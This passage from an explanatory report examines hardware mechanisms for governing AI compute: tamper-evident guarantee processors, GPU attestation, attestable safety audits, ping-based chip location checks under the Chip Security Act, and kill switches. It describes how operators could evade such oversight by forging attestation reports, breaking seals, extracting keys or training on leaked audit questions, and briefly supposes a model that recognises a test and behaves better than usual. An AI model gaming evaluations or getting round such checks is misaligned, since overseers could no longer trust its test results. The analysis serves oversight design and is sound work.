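Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a rack could keep working after a few failures. This would be easier on Nvidia's racks, where GPUs communicate through central switches, than on Google's, where chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

An enclosure that destroys its contents could also disable a healthy chip by accident. Its sensors need a battery in case someone cuts the power, and in the interim report's design, the chip is disabled if the battery also fails. An operator who let the battery run down in storage could therefore lose a chip worth about $30,000. This objection follows from the design, although no named critic seems to have raised it.

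### On the AI chip or beside it?

Petrie and Aarne think that building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security and the best access to data. An attacker can tamper with a wire between two components much more easily than with a connection inside one. Davidad expects future versions to put both processors on the same piece of silicon.

Baker and colleagues disagree, arguing that hardware security problems are "uniquely severe" when the same chip both runs a job and verifies it. Chipmakers compete on speed and release dates, so they have little reason to slow a chip down or delay it to make the checks more secure. A graduate student using a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing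 four million H100s at $30,000 each because of a flaw in the silicon would cost $120 billion.

This is a strong objection to the version Davidad expects in future, but it mostly doesn't apply to the 2025 design, which is based on a network card. Baker and colleagues themselves list FlexHEGs under checks that work from outside the AI chip. A separate guarantee processor can come from a different supplier, be designed for security over speed, and be replaced without discarding the GPU, but it has less access to what the GPU is doing. I expect the separate version to come first because it needs less help from Nvidia.

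Ansari raises a different objection, that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. An attacker who defeats it controls the whole AI chip, whereas Petrie's off-switch design spreads the job over thousands of small blocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. This would work well against a backdoor in one processor, but not against a weakness in the enclosure, because all three would sit inside it.

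### Seals and inspectors

The early proposals set a very high standard for that wall. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the device. If the wall met that standard, governments would not need a register of chips, location tracking or human inspectors.

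By April 2025 the proponents had lowered this standard. Petrie and Aarne wrote that states could probably defeat the best available enclosures, though nobody outside government knows the cost per device. They argued that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done. Ansari's comparison with nuclear inspections supports the same conclusion.

Inspections work better when a cheat has to open more devices. Suppose a country has 100,000 sealed devices, inspectors examine 50 at random, and a broken seal always shows. If the country has opened 10,000 devices to escape a limit on training, the inspectors will miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time. If it has opened one device to steal a model's weights, they will miss it 99.95% of the time. Real seals are also less reliable, and Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people have defeated some used in the Cold War.

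Tamper evidence also doesn't stop a government that openly leaves a treaty, because that government can break every seal and keep the chips. A self-destroying enclosure would make this harder, but a country with its own chip factories could still start making chips without guarantee processors.

Petrie and colleagues think an agreement based on verification could survive anyway, and give conditions under which countries would stay in. A country that defects should have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows, the race should carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning should be no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation shows why these numbers matter. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, then defecting is worth at most:

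0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

A country at all three limits would be almost indifferent between cheating and complying. Inspectors are meant to keep the 75% down by catching a defector early. But a government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is small, or values victory much more highly, would still have reason to cheat.

Relying on inspectors also gives up much of the idea's appeal. The 2024 interim report presented the hardware as a substitute for a trusted third party, which rival governments lack. Petrie and colleagues now consider occasional inspections a practical necessity for early versions, and inspectors need a register of who owns each device and where it is. Each government has to trust that the people who keep the register, choose the samples and enter the data centres are not spies. The hardware still reduces how much inspectors need to learn, since they can check a seal without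 reading the model's weights.

### Prototypes by the end of 2025

The 2024 memo predicted that a concentrated research effort could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated the components at technology readiness levels 2 to 6 and set a goal of raising them all to at least level 7. The interim report from the same month described a proof of concept that engineers were already building from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit. The engineers did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

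In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that took detailed power measurements from outside the AI chip. These measurements help recognise workloads, but the prototype does not test an interlock or a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne were still proposing the main research effort, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects total about 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results into a working system.

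A year later, in April 2026, Ansari still rated FlexHEG claims as "requires R&D", meaning no working prototype had been publicly documented. On that evidence, FlexHEG missed the memo's target by a wide margin. The rating covers only public work and doesn't account for anything funded or built since.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies are building data centres now that they may still use for advanced AI after 2030. They estimated that a well-funded project could deploy a retrofitted version in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate, so a project that began in April 2026 would finish between 2028 and 2030. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would take longer, because older chips would stay useful for years. They estimated that this route would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts work.

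## Signed reports from GPUs about their own software

FlexHEGs would take years to develop, but data-centre GPUs already on sale can sign reports about the software they have loaded. Nvidia introduced this feature with the H100 as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from the company that runs the machine. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that auditors could use similar features to evaluate an AI model without direct access to its weights. Whether an outsider could trust the result depends on what the signature covers and who could forge it.

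### How a GPU signs a report

Nvidia publishes few details of the process, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of it by intercepting the messages between an H100 and its software. It goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor on the GPU can use it.
2. Nvidia certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. This certificate is part of a chain of five that leads back to Nvidia's own root certificate.
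3. When the GPU starts, it takes hashes of its firmware. It combines some of these with the secret key to make a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key.
4. A program called the verifier checks the certificates. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver's copy, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
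5. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh nonce.
6. The GPU uses the attestation key to sign a report. The report contains the nonce, 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, and information identifying the versions of the driver and start-up firmware.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. An old report would have the wrong nonce, so nobody can reuse one. The verifier then downloads Nvidia's list of expected hashes for those versions and compares them with the report.

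If everything matches, the customer can let programs run on the GPU.

Nvidia is involved in almost every step. It makes the key, issues the certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the expected hashes and runs the revocation service. If Nvidia signed a faulty driver, as it did with its mining limiter, and published hashes for it, the report would match those hashes. *Zero Trust Execution Environments*, an essay from the Ethereum software company Flashbots, points out that users of such hardware must also trust that nobody kept a copy of the secret keys.

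### The host processor and the driver

To provide this protection, the GPU needs a host processor from Intel or AMD that can create a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. The customer's program and the Nvidia driver run inside this virtual machine. The host processor signs its own report, which includes a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current system with an Intel processor, in which the customer checks this report together with the GPU's.

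The operator controls the driver in the GPU's ordinary mode, but should not be able to alter it inside the virtual machine. The driver and the GPU agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt what they send each other. The GPU's security therefore depends heavily on the virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into it effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

To test how much of the GPU the operator could still reach, they also tried to read every address in a 16-megabyte region that contains the control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 addresses returned other values. No public document explains what all of these are for, so Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to be more open about them. A hospital might accept Nvidia's word that these addresses are harmless, but a rival government probably would not.

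Large models complicate this further because they need many GPUs. Nvidia's eight-GPU confidential mode for the H100 generation does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation does, but one virtual machine can have at most eight GPUs. A model spread over 72 GPUs would therefore need at least nine virtual machines, and an auditor would have to check the reports from all of them and confirm that the machines were working on the same test.

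### One safety test

Suppose the company that fine-tuned its model on chemistry papers wants to prove that the model refuses to help people make nerve agents. An auditor has 500 secret questions, and the model passes if it gives no harmful answers. The company does not want to share its weights, and the auditor does not want to share the questions because the company could train the model on them.

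*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for this situation. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, which first provides a signed report of its own software. The company and the auditor each check this report, then the company sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Software inside the environment hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and produces a signed statement that links the hashes to the score. This statement goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model can get a signed statement with each answer, confirming that the answer came from the weights that passed.

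If the company did this on Nvidia hardware, the GPU's report would cover the firmware and driver. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of checking such a report, including the driver version and whether the nonce and hashes match. Those results do not identify the model. The audit program in the virtual machine would have to provide the hash of the weights, and the host processor's report would establish that this was the program the auditor had approved.

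| Part of the claim | What the signatures support | What needs further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This model" | The audit program loaded weights with a particular hash | Customers are using the same weights |
| "passed" | The audit program recorded no harmful answers | The model would behave as well outside the test |
| "this safety test" | The test code and questions had particular hashes | The questions cover the danger, and the company had not seen them |
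| "on this chip" | A device with a genuine Nvidia key reported approved firmware | Nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the host |

If the company fine-tuned the model again after the test, the hash of its weights would change, and a customer who checked would notice. But a hash doesn't show whether two different sets of weights behave alike, which became a problem in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. It ran on ordinary processors at Amazon, without a GPU, and had so little memory that they tested a compressed version of a small Llama model. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4%, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on a GPU. They attribute the difference partly to the compression and partly to the shorter context they used. A company could prove that it had made the compressed model from the full one, but a pass by the compressed model would still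 be fairly weak evidence about the full one.

The prototype was also expensive, at $5.80 per 100,000 generated tokens compared with $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version on GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about 5x.

Somebody also has to check what the audit program does. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026), a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that attestation can show that a privacy app's code is running unaltered, but that code might give users privacy or "guaranteed retention of all of their personal data". Similarly, a test program that recorded a pass for every model would still have a valid hash and signature. The auditor therefore needs to review the source code, build the program from it, and compare the resulting hash with the one in the report.

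Even an honest program with the right weights can give a misleading result. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 0.6% of questions like the auditor's. The chance that it answers all 500 safely is:

(1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 5%

So about one in twenty such models would pass. If people asked one that passed 10,000 similar questions a day, it would give about 60 harmful answers a day. A larger test would help, but not if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

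### Protecting a customer from the operator

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) describes how trusted execution environments separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. If a hospital rents a GPU, for example, Microsoft might run the chip, Intel might secure it, and the hospital would control the data. In a safety audit, an AI developer might both run the chip and control the data, and might want the auditor to reach the wrong conclusion.

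Confidentiality hides the developer's work from the auditor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A regulator therefore couldn't use these counters to count FLOP in this mode.

The developer can also choose which machines to use for confidential computing, so it could serve the approved model from those and run a different model elsewhere. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking agreements between rival states, raised the broader problem that a state might build data centres the inspectors did not know about. The draft's author agreed that this was very important but left it out of the design because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

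Gloria Z sees more overlap between the commercial product and what an auditor needs. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services meant to prove that the company cannot read its users' messages. The user's app checks the company providing the service through much the same steps an auditor would use. This is a good reason to think that auditing software could come from commercial products. But the auditor still has to worry about what the operator can do to the hardware.

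### Attacks the makers exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but they list "basic physical attacks" among the threats its product should withstand. Eavesdropping on the connections between components counts as basic. Gu and colleagues give opening the chip's package as an example of a sophisticated attack. However, Nvidia relies on Intel or AMD to protect the data in the host's memory, so those companies' exclusions also affect its customers.

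In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated these protections and forged attestation reports. SecurityWeek reported that their work also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) by saying that physical attacks of this type were outside the scope of its product. In an October 2025 security bulletin, AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel and AMD can fairly reply that they had published the exclusion in advance, but a regulator cannot exclude physical attacks if the developer keeps the servers in its own building.

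A forged report is worse for a regulator than a missing one, because the regulator knows to ask about a missing report but has no reason to suspect a good forgery. A forger could claim, for example, that a model had passed a test that nobody ran.

Safety tests are especially vulnerable because a developer may need to compromise only one machine to cheat. Hiding a large training run might require forging reports from thousands of chips, but a developer could run a safety test once, on one server, and use the result for every copy of the model. A developer that could read the protected memory might not even need to forge the result. It could learn the auditor's 500 questions and train the model to answer them, and the model would then genuinely pass. Both objections follow from the design, though no named critic seems to have made them.

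An auditor could make this harder by choosing the server at random just before the test. If the developer had compromised one server in a thousand, the auditor would pick it only 0.1% of the time. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating a test on different makers' hardware, so that each party can decide which result to trust. But this would put the weights and questions in several places, and an attacker who broke into any one of them could steal both.

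### Guards, inspections and new chips

Keeping the servers in a guarded building is one defence against physical attacks. Most customers of confidential computing already depend on this, because they rent from large cloud companies with good security. But Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) that an attestation does not identify the operator. In Flashbots' example, someone could produce a valid report from a server in "an uncontrolled basement". A location check might help, though it would need evidence beyond the ordinary report. If the developer runs the building, the guards also have to answer to somebody else. The draft design for rival states assumes cameras, sensors or even vetted guards from diverse backgrounds.

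The same draft argues that inspections can deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, even if the hardware is imperfect. If p is the chance of catching the cheat, C is the cost to the cheat of being caught, and G is the gain from cheating, then cheating is not worthwhile when:

p × C > G

If inspectors have a 5% chance of catching each forgery, the loss from being caught has to be more than 20 times the gain from that forgery to deter cheating. As with the broken seals on FlexHEGs, inspection is less useful against a single act of cheating, such as one forged safety test. According to the draft, a state could also practise an attack on its own copy of the equipment, and a failed check might result from a software error or a random chip fault. Inspectors would need an agreed way to investigate before accusing anyone.

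Key revocation works well if somebody knows which chip an attacker has compromised. Nvidia can revoke that chip's certificate, and verifiers that check with its service will reject later reports. But a forger who goes undetected may never lose the certificate. If a weakness affected a whole generation of processors, their maker could revoke all the certificates, but that would also cut off every honest customer. Rival states might not trust the maker to make that decision. The draft doubts that they would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

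A lasting repair would probably require new processors. Intel cannot fix its memory encryption by updating its processors' microcode (their low-level instructions), and AMD plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview on an Ethereum research forum. Flashbots wants engineers to build fast server chips with the meshes and sensors that smart cards already use to detect tampering. These features could complement a tamper-evident enclosure like the one proposed for FlexHEGs.

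The draft favors giving up on chips that rival states must both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Gloria Z agrees that the difficulty of auditing hardware is the biggest problem, but thinks that companies selling private AI services have a financial reason to help solve some of the other problems. Most of their customers, though, want protection from hackers and curious employees, and may not pay extra for a chip that could withstand a government.

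## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A signed report from a GPU identifies its firmware but not the GPU's location. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia and a smuggled one in Shenzhen could produce equally valid reports. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make exporters verify that nobody has diverted their AI chips to places such as China. One method it allows is timing how long a chip takes to answer a message.

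### Timing a reply

Supporters call this ping-based location verification. It needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, and works roughly like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

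Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so if the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip's distance from the server is at most:

200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km

The response delay gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server, and the chip may be much closer. Indirect cable routes, network equipment, and the time the chip needs to sign its response all add delay, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light. A chip next door to the server on a congested network might therefore take as long to respond as one 100 km away.

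A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is near an approved site, but a slow one does not show that it is in China. A rule based on delay must therefore require owners to prove that their chips are where they should be, and somebody has to follow up on slow and missing replies.

Even the upper bound depends on how the signal travels. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second.

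| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 milliseconds | 80 km | 120 km |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) in its publication *The Chip Security Act*. Achieving this with a single landmark server at fibre speeds would require the server to be within 80 km of the data centre and to receive a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. If the chip took 2 milliseconds to sign its reply, that alone would add 200 km to the bound on its distance. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but the result would then be an estimate rather than a bound, and an owner who found a way to sign faster could make a chip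 appear closer than it was.

Telling one country from another is often much easier. Singapore is more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 20 milliseconds for a reply from the mainland by fibre. A reply within 5 milliseconds rules out the mainland, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Checking a data centre 60 km from a closed border would require a nearby server and much better timing.

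### Whose signature is it?

The timer measures the distance to whatever device signed the nonce. As long as the key exists only inside the chip, a relay near the server does not help a smuggler, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back. But if someone extracted the key, a computer near the server could send a fast reply with a valid signature while the chip ran in another country.

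A smuggler has physical access to the chip, as did the researchers who forged attestation reports in 2025, and might be able to extract its key. But each chip has its own key, so hiding 500 chips would mean extracting 500 keys, although a shared flaw could make the later ones easy to extract. It would be simpler for the smuggler to leave the chips disconnected. The verifier would know that the chips were missing, but not where they had gone. This could still be useful, because it would give the exporter a reason to stop selling to that customer.

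Nvidia already has location software that customers can choose to install. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software uses the GPU's confidential computing features instead of GPS, and Nvidia presents it as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs, starting with the Blackwell generation. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

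In both cases, the owner wants to know where the chips are, but a smuggler could decline to install an optional program. Nvidia has since moved closer to what a regulator would want. In early December 2026, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that the company would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

### What the bill would require

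Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. An August 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required exported chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification". By June 2026, when Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill, the wording had become broader. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) requires a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". It gives the Secretary of Commerce four kinds to choose from:

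- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location checks that use secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies. The rules would cover only data-centre products outside the United States. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence, or a physical change to a chip for location checks. Since the first two options rely on people, an exporter might comply with the Chip Security Act without adding any security feature to a chip.

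The table shows the main deadlines in the June amendment, with dates that assume the president signs it into law on 31 December 2026.

| Time allowed | Date | The Secretary's task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms to expect |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | End of 2027 | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
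| 2 years | End of 2028 | Assess possible improvements, including how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale |
| Up to 2 years after that assessment | End of 2030 | Decide whether to require the improvements |

The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left US chips competing against enough foreign chips not subject to the rules. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with a quantitative justification.

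The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to need ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million over about five years. It also expected companies' costs to stay below a legal threshold of $214 million a year, but it counted only the cost of supplying information. It left out the cost of the security mechanisms themselves because the law does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate. The estimate therefore does little to settle how expensive location checks would be.

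The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version in March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico).

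Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. As of 8 December, location rules were close to passing but were not yet law. The details might differ from the June amendment. A former White House official told Reuters that negotiators had softened another of the bill's chip measures, on chipmaking equipment.

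### How much smuggling is there?

Lawmakers at first had to argue that AI chips were being diverted at all. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements together.

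The scale of chip smuggling to China is still in dispute. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. If these were all H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

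Smuggled chips might be a small share of China's total and still be enough for a large training run if one developer could gather them. They would matter much less if they were scattered among hundreds of small buyers.

### Untested technology

In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to consider alternatives to the Chip Security Act. They objected that nobody had shown the technology to work at global scale or tested its reliability, security, or resistance to adversaries. They wanted a review led by NIST, the US standards agency, before Congress required anything, and more money for existing export enforcement.

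The CAIS Action Fund replied that this creates a "Catch-22", in which the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. It pointed to working prototypes on H100s and quoted Nvidia as saying location software was "technically feasible to develop". Foster's later account of what Nvidia's representatives said in private supports this, although Nvidia has not confirmed it. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that he had not asked them why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

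This evidence is convincing for the basic measurement. Signed replies and timers are familiar technology, and Nvidia would hardly require tracking for some customers if it could not build it. But the prototype finds an H100 belonging to a cooperative owner. It has not been tested against a smuggler, and Foster does not mention such a test either, so the associations' complaint about adversaries still stands.

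Under the June amendment, the Secretary would have to estimate the cost of defeating improved mechanisms at scale, but not until two years after enactment, when exporters would already have had to use the first mechanisms for a year. Learning from the first mechanisms in use might be reasonable, because a failed location check, unlike a failed licence check, does not stop a chip from working. A false alarm would lead only to an investigation.

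A missed diversion could be more serious. The amendment lets the Secretary recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. If the government allowed more sales to a risky region because it trusted the location checks, and smugglers then found a way round them, more chips might reach China than under the old rules. This objection follows from the bill's design, though no named critic seems to have made it. It is a good reason to test the checks against determined attackers before relying on them to relax any export rule.

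### Disconnected data centres

The trade associations also pointed out that many data centres have an intermittent internet connection or none. Operators often disconnect, or "air-gap", a data centre to protect secrets. A chip in an air-gapped data centre cannot answer a landmark server on the internet. A landmark server inside the building would not help much by itself, because the verifier would need another way to confirm where that server was.

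The CAIS Action Fund replied that disconnected sites could use audits or company statements instead. This answers the claim that they could not comply, but it replaces a physical measurement with trust in an auditor or a company. A smuggler's front company would have an incentive to claim that its data centre was disconnected and ask for a yearly visit. The Secretary could respond by offering this option only to well-known operators, since the amendment allows different rules for different companies.

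The chips' own keys could strengthen these visits. An auditor who only counted boxes might accept fakes, or chips borrowed from another site. If the auditor instead connected a portable computer to each GPU and had it sign a nonce, the signatures would show which registered chips were present, and no data would have to leave the building. But like a delay-based check, this would fail if someone extracted the keys from the chips.

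### Tens of millions of chips

The associations also objected that it would be difficult to track tens of millions of chips and servers around the world, including those already in use. The CAIS Action Fund answered that GPUs already transmit data about their temperature and power use, and that a software update could add a location check.

The landmark servers could easily handle the messages. If 20 million chips each answered one ping a day, the servers would check about 230 signatures a second. Investigating the chips that did not answer would take more work. If 1% of the chips were in storage, awaiting repair or switched off, 200,000 would not respond, which is more than smugglers supposedly took to China in 2024.

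Investigators could narrow down which chips to pursue, among those that don't respond to location checks, by looking at who bought them. A large cloud company with 1% of its GPUs silent probably has some broken machines, while a new company whose 500 GPUs all went silent a month after delivery needs a visit. The June amendment would give companies a reasonable time to repair a failed mechanism before reporting it. With only ten extra staff, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to leave most of the early investigation to the companies that sold the chips.

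Chips already abroad are harder to cover. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it to or within a foreign country, so a chip that stays with its current owner might never be subject to it. Nvidia could offer a software update for older chips, but anyone running smuggled ones would have no reason to install it. Location checks could help prevent future smuggling but would do little to find chips already smuggled.

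### Foreign customers

In a March 2026 statement, the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the bill's mechanisms were feasible. It also argued that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven" features could undermine trust in American chips around the world and hurt efforts to export American AI technology. DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* has the full text.

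Some evidence of this comes from China. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chips. They mentioned the calls in Congress for tracking, and claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Congress had not passed anything, so the proposal alone was enough to cause Nvidia trouble. But Chinese regulators had other reasons to be wary of an American supplier, so their reaction is weak evidence about what a customer in Norway or Brazil would do.

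The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would increase exports. Without them, the government has to block sales to any region where smuggling is likely, which pushes honest buyers towards Chinese suppliers. A buyer in Malaysia might well accept a daily ping in return for being allowed to buy the chips. This argument depends on Commerce relaxing its controls, but the amendment would only require the Secretary to report any recommendations for doing so. If exporters got the checks without the extra sales, the association's complaint would look much stronger.

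The association objected to mandating features on the chip, and audits would avoid that problem. So industry would most easily accept the version of the bill that relies least on hardware, but critics on the other side consider that version too weak.

### Too slow and too predictable?

Laiba Rehman is a blogger who says she has no legal experience. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), she objects that the version the House committee passed in March only requires audits to be "periodic". Unless inspections are random or at very short notice, the people being inspected can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. In a chip inventory, the evidence would be an empty rack, so a cheat with enough warning would have to bring the chips back to fill it.

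Infrequent audits would be a problem even if nobody knew the date in advance. If a dealer diverted 500 H100s the day after an annual audit, the chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP before the next one. That is about 60% of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. With daily pings, a missed response would signal a possible diversion within a day. Bot Mutiny cites MIT Technology Review's report that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found ping-based checks to be the most cost-effective option. The bill would let Commerce choose them but would not require it to.

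Rehman also points out that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version. Commerce now has a year, rather than 180 days, to require the first mechanisms, and the assessment of stronger ones is due after two years rather than one. The Secretary "may" now require any suitable improvements, which the earlier version made mandatory. In the worst case, better mechanisms would arrive about four years after the law is enacted. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the delays, but notes that the deadlines are maximums and wants Commerce to move faster.

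The June amendment weakened the March version further. The March version required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under the June amendment, the rule "may include" such a requirement. Without this requirement, a law against smuggling would depend on companies volunteering damaging information about their own customers.

Rehman would also require the government to keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and user, because inspectors could use it to verify a future treaty. The June amendment lets Commerce keep one but does not require it. This provision is awkward for the bill's defenders because the CAIS Action Fund assures customers that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem, yet the Secretary could demand any information needed for the register. A register would make enforcement easier but give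 foreign customers a better reason to worry about surveillance.

According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This would turn a system for finding missing chips into one that could disable chips, and would bring in compute licensing's problems with keys, stockpiled licences and accidental shutdowns.

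### An approved chip with a remote user

The trade associations had one objection that better timing would not resolve. A company in China can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, or send an engineer there with a suitcase of hard drives. The GPUs never leave the approved building, so they would pass every ping and audit. The CAIS Action Fund answers most of the industry's objections, but not this one.

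The fund's closing summary says the Act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". The fund offers this as reassurance to customers who worry about spying, and it is a fair point in the bill's favour. But it also means that a location check, like a geofence, gives no direct evidence about whether a model is safe.

Location checks could still reduce the danger indirectly by keeping chips away from a government or group that would use them to build something harmful. How much this helps depends on who the dangerous developers are. The bill would not apply to chips inside the United States, so an American company could train a dangerous model there without any location checks.

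The December defence bill addresses remote use separately. It would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to the former official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote. Cloud companies, which can check who is paying for an account and where they log in from, would probably do much of the enforcement.

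## The dispute over remote kill switches

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing but does not stop it from running. A kill switch would let someone other than the operator disable the chip. Digital Journal's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's co-founders told the BBC in September 2026 that kill switches for AI might have to become mandatory. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported that experts were still considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

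The term "kill switch" covers quite different products. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that stops a software agent by blocking the credentials it needs. The company that runs the agent controls that switch. CNAS's 2024 proposal for chips that work only with a valid operating licence would give control to someone else, and chipmakers object to this second kind of switch.

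### Nvidia's argument

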